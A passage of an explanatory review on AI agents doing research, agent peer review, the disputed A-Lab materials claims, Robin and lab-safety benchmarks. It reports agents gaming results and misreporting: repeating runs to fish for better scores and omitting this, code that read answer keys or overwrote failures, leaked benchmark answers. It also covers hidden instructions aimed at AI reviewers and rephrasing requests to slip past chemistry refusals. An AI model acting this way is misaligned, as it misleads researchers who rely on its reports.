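Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. This is a form of the post-hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found in earlier systems. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

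GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved differently in the repeated TabPFN project, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. A likely reason is that Epoch AI's task had a score to raise and the TabPFN project did not. Honest reporting on an open-ended question is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest when it has a score to beat.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial version of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These agents had the right idea available, so their difficulty was making it work. This is consistent with the completed engineering in the shadow evaluations, because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a method to perform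 as well as it did for its inventors.

### Rediscovering published findings

A more favourable result comes from Station, an environment in which six agents built on three companies' models choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave Station the questions behind three ICLR oral papers, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. Before the runs, they divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings. Station recovered an average of 62.7% of them, compared with 15.4% for a team of Codex agents and 14.4% to 20.6% for The AI Scientist-v2. GPT-5.5 graded the results, and experts in a blinded check largely agreed with its grades.

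Du and Chung designed Station to stop agents from dropping difficult ideas too soon, as the TabPFN agent did. Each agent has to commit to a research proposal for a fixed period, and a supervising agent allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases. The agents also have to consider at regular intervals whether human researchers would find their work important. On one paper, Station recovered 75.8% of the findings with these two mechanisms and 57.9% without them. The Codex agents recovered only 6.1%, so most of Station's lead must have another cause, perhaps its mixture of models.

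The 62.7% measures how much of a known answer the agents found, whereas Africa and Nguyen graded whole papers. Station's agents also received materials such as trained models, which narrowed the search. The score also does not penalise uninteresting work. When an author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals, 75% scored 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused too much on minor details. An agent's report could therefore include most of the known findings and still show the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues describe.

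### Letting agents choose the question

In the shadow evaluations and in Station, people supplied the questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose its own and reported five consecutive runs, including a pilot. The only guidance on subject matter was a procedure for finding uses of recent technology and a sentence or two about societal problems that could be studied with open data. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, wrote 77 candidate questions across the five runs and completed a paper in each. Four of the papers used numerical summaries of satellite images, for instance to map small wetlands.

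No human expert has graded these papers yet. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each paper twice and gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 on a ten-point conference scale. They rated most of the papers at or near workshop level and none clearly at main-conference level. Nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions, so they can't be compared with the scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 in the shadow evaluations.

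Before that, another AI reviewer had rerun the experiments in each first draft and reproduced the reported numbers. It mainly criticised how the drafts interpreted the results. In one study, the agent tested whether the satellite summaries helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. Its planned control, which used shuffled summaries, produced changes as large as the real summaries did. The agent still reported an improvement in the draft's abstract, against a rule it had written before seeing the results. After the review, it concluded that it had not established any improvement.

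Criticism made this paper more rigorous, and weakening the claim was the right response, but the question did not become more interesting. The external reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly guess the main answer from how the agent set up the study. An agent that chooses its own question can choose one it knows it can finish, so five completed papers are weaker evidence of ability than five answers to someone else's questions would be.

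### A quarter of a company's research work

Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) seems hard to reconcile with two rejected papers. The figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this kind of measurement as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

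The 26% is a share of all the company's AI research and development, much of which may not resemble an open-ended research project. Suppose well-specified engineering made up 60% of the work. If Claude led 43% of that engineering and nothing else, it would lead about 26% of the total. Agents that complete all the engineering but cannot answer the research question, as in the shadow evaluations, could therefore produce this figure. People at the company also choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably pick those that Claude does well.

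## A society of 936 agents: peer review that runs the code

A specialist can need days to assess one paper by an agent, so people will not be able to review the papers if agents write hundreds of them. In *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe a community of agents that reviewed one another's work. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a chat workspace and a preprint server (a website for papers that have not been peer reviewed). Schmidgall also co-developed Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested.

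*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study that grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves. Most experiments trained or examined language models with up to 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

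The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. ScientistOne keeps this kind of evidence chain for its own papers, and the ledger extended it to a whole community. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

This is good evidence that the papers reported their outputs correctly, but the outputs can still be wrong. Agents once plotted thousands of error messages from a service that was limiting their requests and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every point on such a graph can have a correct ledger entry. A ledger can also link a number to a real file from the wrong experiment, so the matching program in *Beyond fabrication* also tests whether the words around a number fit its source.

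Some of the agents' habits compare well with those of human scientists. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own work before publishing it. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit.

### The editor who read the code

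In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. When an outage of model credits stopped them, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a gap between code and claim in each:

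- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

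Both percentages are consistent with a test of 48 questions, with 44 correct answers before the correction and 31 after it. If the test was that size and guessing would get half the questions right, luck alone would produce a score at least as far from half as 31 about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The method may still have worked to some extent, but the leak made a doubtful result look very strong.

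All three papers had such gaps, but three papers are too few to show how common the gaps were. The result is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. Reading the code took the editor only about five minutes per paper, and it exposed flaws that would have made the published results meaningless.

### Criticisms turned into scripts

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. According to Maier, the referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. An editor who rejected every paper that drew the objection would have been wrong in 10 of 21 rejections.

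The objection sometimes had a basis, because the corrected versions openly disclosed the limitation, and a human referee might also complain about an admitted weakness. But only a hidden weakness misleads readers, so an editor needs to know whether the paper disclosed it. According to the journal's editor, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited with their papers.

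| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' major criticisms were more than twice as likely as their minor ones to overturn a conclusion. But about half of the major criticisms did not overturn one, and an editor who tested only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that did. Text-only referees may be most useful for suggesting what to test. These counts don't measure how many papers were wrong, because several criticisms can concern the same paper and a script can itself contain a mistake.

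Many of the agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. MoltJournal, another venue where agents review one another, therefore draws its panels from different model families where possible, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026). Fujimura's study also used a reviewer from a different family than the research agent. The research agent had to supply a single command that regenerated every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model, which made the study easy to rerun.

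### The same reviewer with and without tools

The agents' journal did not compare text-only and executed review under controlled conditions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They inserted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, into 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Some errors changed a number or an equation, some misrepresented a cited paper, and others were general problems such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text.

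Two of the 12 reviewers they tested used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, with essentially the same detailed instructions. One answered in a single step, while the other worked in Claude Code, where it could run programs and look up papers. The table shows the share of errors each one found.

| Type of error | Astrophysics, single step | Astrophysics, with tools | Machine learning, single step | Machine learning, with tools |
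|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Mathematics | 55.0% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Citations | 20.9% | 26.7% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| General | 58.1% | 55.6% | 68.9% | 75.6% |
| All | 53.3% | 61.0% | 72.2% | 73.3% |

In astrophysics, the tools brought significant gains in finding numerical and mathematical errors, the two kinds that a short program can check. None of the gains in machine learning was significant, but Zubeldia and colleagues point out that those papers contained fewer numerical and mathematical statements to check. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5, answering in a single step with the detailed instructions, found 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics, as many as Claude with tools.

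Agents also don't always use the tools they have. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing a program. It found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the 36.7% that the same model found in a single step. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 substantial programs but still never downloaded a cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. DeepScientist had the same weakness as Claude Code, inventing references without once using its lookup tools.

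Running the code does not prevent false alarms either. Most systems had false positive rates below 10% on the original papers, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than other objections. Among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified these objections as true or false, so the figures may favour Skepthical.

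None of these reviewers received the code behind the studies. Their programs checked the numbers printed in the papers, for instance whether percentages added up to 100. These checks could not have revealed any of the three gaps that the journal's editor found, because a script that overwrites failures can produce consistent numbers. To measure the value of reading code, researchers would have to insert errors into the code of sound studies, then give some reviewers only the paper and others both the paper and the code. They would also need to include studies without errors, because the journal's results do not show how often reviewers who read code raise false alarms.

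### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Running the code did much less to correct what the agents wrote about their results. According to Maier, 552 of the abstracts reported null results, and 68% of these treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. That is about 375 abstracts, or 40% of everything the agents published.

A small example shows the mistake. Suppose an agent tests a new training method on 100 questions. The new model answers 68 correctly, and the old model answers 60 of another 100 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is

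0.08 ± 1.96 · √(0.68 × 0.32/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.08 ± 0.13

The data therefore fit anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 21. Because this range includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. If the agent writes that the new method "has no effect", it rules out a gain of 8 points, which its data make more likely than a gain of zero. It should write that the test was too small to show whether the method has an effect.

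An agent needs a much narrower interval to support a claim of no meaningful effect. With 10,000 questions per model and scores of 60.3% and 60.0%, the interval runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.7. If the agent had decided beforehand that a gain below two points would not matter, it could conclude that the method is not worth using.

In the first case, every number in the paper is right. A ledger would lead to the correct files, and a rerun would give 68 and 60 again, but the sentence that interprets these numbers is wrong. The journal flagged some form of overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. A venue could catch many such cases by requiring every claim of no effect to include an interval and the smallest effect that would matter.

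Human researchers make this mistake too. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding contain it. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that an effect existed but the study had missed it. An earlier study they cite found the error in 72% of abstracts, close to the agents' 68%.

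*Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found a much lower rate, with 29% of 63 statements from abstracts claiming that there was no effect. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because Murphy and colleagues counted a statement that two groups were "similar" as an error and that study did not. The agents do not appear to be worse than psychologists in this respect. They probably learned the habit from the papers in their training data.

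### Compared with 202 human preprints

Ahmad and colleagues also compared the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and rated each text on a ten-point scale. A positive number in the table means the agents' studies scored higher.

| Quality | Agents' score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
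| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail for reproducing the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage over humans came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. The advantage is therefore better evidence for that procedure than for agents in general. Maier reports that papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower than the human preprints. The difference was not significant, but this does not show that the two groups were equally good. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) was too broad in reporting that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans.

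The judges are another weakness because they read only text. They could rate how rigorous an experiment sounded but not discover that a script had overwritten the failures. In the same study, the researchers tested 21 text-only judge configurations, and all of them failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled. The highest score in the table was for matching claims to evidence, which the judges thought the agents did better than people. That is hard to reconcile with the agents' abstracts, since 68% of those with null results claimed too much. The human preprints may have been worse, or the judges may have rewarded careful-sounding prose.

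Removing the authors' names does not hide a language model's style. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 conference papers were closer to the average human score than an individual human reviewer's were, but the study warns that this agreement does not rule out a bias towards certain ways of writing. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that most models give higher scores than people do. That alone would not distort the comparison, because it would raise both groups' scores, but a preference for prose by other language models would distort it.

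The gap in novelty looks small in these ratings but much larger in a second comparison. The agents' largest topic was continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The human papers also offered a solution that beat the strongest baseline more often, in 76% of cases compared with 11% for the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and proposed no solution.

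Part of this difference comes from selection. Conferences prefer papers with new methods and better scores, and human researchers whose methods failed may never have submitted papers about them. The agents' studies had not been through such a filter, and failures earned as much credit as successes. Even so, a gap of 70 percentage points is probably too large for selection to explain fully, and Station's agents, too, proposed many studies of minor details.

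### Reviewing the code of human papers

The agents worked under conditions that few human scientists share. Every study came with code and data, and most took few resources to rerun. An agent that withdrew a paper did not risk a job or a grant. The results are therefore little evidence of how people would respond to a reviewer who reads their code. Some authors already try to manipulate AI reviewers, and Torres mentions researchers who hid instructions for them in published figures.

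Text-only review probably has the same limits for papers written by humans, since a reader cannot see a leak that appears only in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the AI reviewers had examined the authors' code, and checking the code confirmed one reviewer's claim of data leakage. One expert commented that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find such a problem. Another expert thought an AI reviewer was right but could not be sure without reading all of the code. An editor who receives such a report still needs a person or program to check it.

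AI reviews based only on the text can nevertheless be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews surpassed those of well-paid human experts on every measure the two researchers could construct. Earlier comparisons that they cite were mixed. At *BMJ Open*, for example, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles. If AI reviewers are now better than people at assessing a manuscript, editors have a good reason to use them, but even the best review will not reveal what the manuscript leaves out.

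*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that venues in computational fields start peer review with the code. Authors would submit their programs and data with a short list of claims, and name the script and measure that support each one. The venue's AI system would run the scripts, look for leaks and unfair baselines, and write a summary that the authors cannot edit. Human reviewers would work from this summary and make the decision.

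In Chen's invented example, researchers submit a program that schedules network traffic. The system confirms that the program reduces delays, but only on synthetic traffic. It marks a claim about lost data as partly supported because one of the baselines crashed. It marks a third claim, that the program would work in real 5G networks, as unsupported because no script tests it. Reviews like this would expose many claims that go further than the experiment. They would be harder to apply to studies that are expensive to repeat, for which Chen suggests a smaller set of tests and full reruns of a sample. The proposal has not been tried at a real venue.

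### Symposium

Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a shared record that shows why agents think their results support their claims. Neither a ledger nor a rerun does this. Pratt designed the record for small research communities that use many different agents. Agents publish data, analyses and arguments to a history that nobody can alter. To correct a mistake, an agent publishes a new entry that names the old one and explains how the new entry replaces it.

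An argument must include a claim, the conditions under which it should hold, a verdict, the reasoning behind the verdict, and the argument's purpose. The purpose matters because evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may be too weak for a medical recommendation. Each part of the claim needs evidence, a declared assumption, or support from another part of the argument. An agent can cite data as evidence only if their publisher has declared them suitable for that use, and the citation can point to a single table cell. The agent can also state which result would have counted against the claim.

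Pratt illustrates this with an invented experiment that reduces the protein MYC in lung cancer cells. The agent calibrates the test by measuring known amounts of cell material, then measures the treated cells. Their signal is too faint for the calibrated range, so the agent records the protein as "below 0.1" of its normal level, not as zero. Anyone who later claimed the protein had disappeared would have to cite that entry, and a reader who checked it would see that the test could not show this.

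The software checks that an agent has filled in the required fields and that its citations point to something that exists, but it does not judge the contents. It would accept a reason that explains nothing, and it would let an agent declare invented data to be evidence. All three submissions whose code the journal's editor read could have met these requirements. Pratt leaves such problems to the community, whose agents can publish critical reviews of one another's arguments.

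Pratt has released working software, but trials with researchers are still to come. A useful trial would give two groups of agents the same null results and have only one group write them up as Symposium arguments. If the required fields make agents think about what their evidence can support, as Pratt intends, the Symposium group should claim less often that a non-significant result shows no effect.

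## Robot laboratories: disputed discoveries and hazardous experiments

A reviewer can check a computational study by rerunning its code, but checking a chemistry experiment requires making the sample again. However, the experiment's result comes from a real sample, and an agent cannot improve it by editing a file. Ding and colleagues therefore regard laboratory tests as stronger verification than checks done only in software. They also mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose measurements were real but whose conclusions chemists disputed.

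### How A-Lab makes and identifies a compound

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Specialised machine-learning programs make its decisions, not a general-purpose language model. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days.

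The researchers first gave A-Lab a list of target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. These compounds should be stable but were missing from the main database of measured structures. For each target, one program looked for similar compounds in 33,343 published procedures and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Another program predicted the heating temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground the product.

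The robots put the powder into an X-ray diffractometer to identify what it contained. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on its structure, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. A neural network compared the measured pattern with reference patterns and estimated which compounds were in the powder. The network had no measured patterns for the targets, so it used patterns simulated from their calculated structures. A second program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

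If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab moved on to another target. Otherwise, another program used the result to choose a new recipe. People refilled supplies and dealt with mechanical faults, but no chemist had to approve an identification before the next experiment.

### From 41 novel compounds to 36

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the identifications on social media. He later worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full analysis. In March 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues) concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

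Their main objection concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, two elements such as tin and antimony occupy separate positions in a repeating arrangement, whereas in a disordered crystal they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it cannot represent a position that is half tin and half antimony. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one.

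One of A-Lab's targets was an ordered compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s. The two versions produce almost identical X-ray patterns because an atom's scattering strength depends on its number of electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

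In other cases, the pattern can distinguish between the two versions. The predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The sample was more likely a mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a familiar material. In such a crystal, the size of the repeating unit changes in proportion to the composition:

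a = (1 − x) · 4.214 + x · 4.172

Here a is the length of the repeating unit in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and x is the share of the metal atoms that are nickel. The reported length of 4.203 gives x ≈ 0.26, close to the 25% nickel in the recipe.

Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the paper classified as full successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

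| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model matched the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he presented new evidence that the samples contained the right elements. Chemistry World quotes him as accepting that a person could do a better refinement, but saying that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. The evidence about elements does not answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements, and a mixture of known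 compounds can have the same overall composition as the target.

The formal correction, *Author Correction*, followed in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in it that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand.

| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
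| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

They dropped one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, gives a misattribution rate of 12%, which matches five compounds out of 41 and so probably includes the dropped one. The doubtful identifications alone make up four out of 40, or 10%. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title, although its one-sentence summary still mentions 41 novel compounds.

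The 36 compounds in the correction are not the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The critics' list includes two that people made by reheating A-Lab's samples and leaves out seven that each made up less than half of the powder produced. The two analyses also use different standards. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, so a sample of a known disordered compound can count as a success. A-Lab may therefore have made most of its targets without discovering any new compounds.

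Neither analysis is ideal evidence about individual compounds. Szymanski and colleagues were checking their own work, though outside reviewers assessed it. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and do not present their fits as definitive. The critics' case on novelty is stronger, since Szymanski and colleagues accept in the corrected paper that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

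### When a real measurement supports two answers

A-Lab's X-ray patterns were genuine, and an auditor could have traced every reported compound to a stored file. The weak step was the inference from the pattern to the compound. How much a pattern should change a chemist's mind depends on how well it fits each possible explanation:

P(new | pattern) / P(known | pattern) = [P(pattern | new) / P(pattern | known)] × [P(new) / P(known)]

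Suppose a chemist considers a known disordered compound nine times as likely as a new ordered one, and the pattern fits the new one better by a factor of 1.2. The odds in favour of the new compound are then 1.2 × 1/9, a probability of about 12%. A program that does not test for the known compound would find a good fit and report a success. Scanning the same powder again would not reveal the mistake, because the pattern would be the same.

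Such a mistake can also affect later experiments. A-Lab kept a database of the reactions it had observed and used it to skip recipes whose outcome it could already predict. This reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets. If the software misidentifies a product, it may skip recipes that would have worked, and because those recipes are never run, there are no results from them that might reveal the error.

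Members of the A-Lab team have since developed better identification software. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts from the known compounds that the sample's elements could form. It adds them to its model one at a time, as long as each addition improves the fit by at least 2%, up to a default limit of five compounds. It then lists every combination that fits well. If a mixture of known compounds explains the pattern as well as the hoped-for new compound does, the user sees both and can ask an expert or make another kind of measurement.

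Dara's extra answers help only if someone uses them, and the laboratory described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) runs Dara on its samples but accepts the best-fitting combination as the result. Its analysis also allows broader peaks for the target structure than for other compounds, which may be physically justified but makes the target easier to fit. The software identified the main compounds in every pattern, though it sometimes missed small impurities or assigned several versions of the target to one peak. The language-model agents that choose the next experiment also receive the quality of each fit, which gives them some warning of a doubtful result.

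A laboratory's list of target compounds can be wrong even if it identifies its products correctly. Juelsholt (2025) argues in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that newer prediction tools still mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. For example, Microsoft's MatterGen proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as new, but the sample chemists made was disordered.

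### Robin: people do the laboratory work

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, leaves the physical experiments to people. It combines two agents that search the literature with a third, Finch, that analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) first described the system in *Robin*, and *Nature* published the work a year later, in May 2026.

Researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, the system proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye take up more debris. It then suggested and ranked 30 existing drugs, and people tested the top five. One of these, Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the best of the ten in the second round was ripasudil, which is used in Japan to treat glaucoma.

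People made decisions as well as carrying out instructions. They used fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had chosen for the cells to swallow, because the beads were available. To get reliable analyses from Finch, specialists also had to write careful instructions for it. FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which overlooks these decisions.

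People also analysed the raw data, so readers can see how much the result depends on the analysis. An instrument measures the light from each cell, and the analyst decides which signals come from single, living cells. Finch found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, whereas the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysts also subtracted background light, but there was so little of it that this step probably does not explain the difference.

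Both analyses support testing ripasudil further, but they would lead to very different expectations of how well it works. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the answers, but like the repeated readings by Faraday's judge, this would not remove an error that appears every time.

The comparison between the two drugs is also uncertain. The researchers gave the cells ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 because they took each drug's concentration from earlier publications. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

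The version in *Nature* adds a second candidate, an experimental drug called KL001, and tests in cells taken directly from human tissue. These are experiments on cells, and cells swallowing more beads does not show that patients would see better. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

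### Slow and uncertain feedback

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics, where results are easy to check, with fields that need laboratory tests, as Google DeepMind's essay does. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. They consider it still often a matter of anecdotal evidence that AI systems can complete the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis.

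Suppose an agent proposes 30 drugs, of which three work. A laboratory test detects 80% of the drugs that work but gives a positive result for 10% of those that don't. On average, the test will produce 2.4 true positives and 2.7 false ones, so fewer than half of the positive results are right. If the researchers repeat the test on the positives and the errors are independent, about 88% of the drugs that test positive twice will work.

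The second test might take seconds on a computer but could take weeks in a laboratory. An agent that doesn't wait for it would base its next hypotheses on results that are mostly wrong. Repeating the tests would not have corrected A-Lab's identifications, which needed a different kind of measurement or a better list of alternatives.

The cost of a test also affects what researchers can learn from predictions. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project led by the Toyota Research Institute in which computer screening cost about $2.50 per compound identified. The researchers then selected only six compounds to make and reported one new crystal. Researchers test few predictions in a laboratory, so the choice of which ones to test matters a great deal. Fang and colleagues would have scientists make that choice and the AI system keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

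### Three kinds of protection

A laboratory agent can also cause physical harm. If an agent damages its software container, the developers can start again from a copy, but they can't undo a fire or a release of toxic gas. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang et al., 2024) sorts the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and the possible effect on the outside world. A user may ask for something dangerous on purpose, or may ask for something harmless and get a dangerous procedure.

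They propose three kinds of protection:

- **Human regulation.** People control who may use the agent and what it may do. A chemist might have to approve any reaction that produces gas.
- **Agent alignment.** Developers train the model to recognise dangerous requests and refuse them, or to suggest a safer method.
- **Environmental feedback.** The agent receives information about the effects of its actions and adjusts to them. For example, it could stop heating when a sensor shows rising pressure.

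The three complement one another. A well-aligned model may refuse to plan a dangerous synthesis but fail to predict that a harmless-looking mixture will overheat. A sensor can detect the heat but not whether the user intends to misuse the product. This position paper argues for the framework but doesn't measure how many accidents or misuses it would prevent.

### Do models recognise dangerous experiments?

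*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on skills they would need in a chemistry laboratory. One of its three parts, SynthRefusal, covers requests about harmless compounds, controlled substances and designer drugs, which resemble controlled substances but have a different structure. A good model should refuse the dangerous requests but not the harmless ones.

Refusals varied a great deal between models, and also depended on the class of compound, how the request represented the molecule and how much the model reasoned before answering. Some models could distinguish well-known controlled substances from harmless compounds but did poorly on unfamiliar relatives of the controlled ones. These models may have memorised which compounds are forbidden without learning what makes them harmful, in which case they would offer little more protection than a list of banned compounds.

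The sensitivity to notation is also a practical problem. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and its decisions on differently written versions are independent, someone who tries five versions would have a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. A laboratory can avoid this weakness by converting every molecule to one standard form before a separate program checks it.

Refusing more often is only a partial solution. If few requests are dangerous, most refusals may be mistaken, just as most of an LLM judge's flags would be wrong when few papers contain an error. Chemists who see mostly mistaken refusals may look for ways around the filter.

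These tests mainly concern what a user asks for. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests models that control laboratory robots and interpret images as well as text. The models must identify hazards, avoid following unsafe instructions and stay within set limits over many steps. A robot that finishes the experiment by ignoring a hazard fails, even though it would get full marks on a benchmark that counted only finished experiments. *SciHazard* (2026) also scores separate components of harm instead of giving a single verdict.

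A good result on any of these benchmarks wouldn't establish how a model would behave in a particular laboratory, because a test can include a spill or an unlabelled bottle but not every possible equipment fault. Laboratories therefore need protections that work even when the model makes the wrong decision.

### Approvals, equipment limits and screened orders

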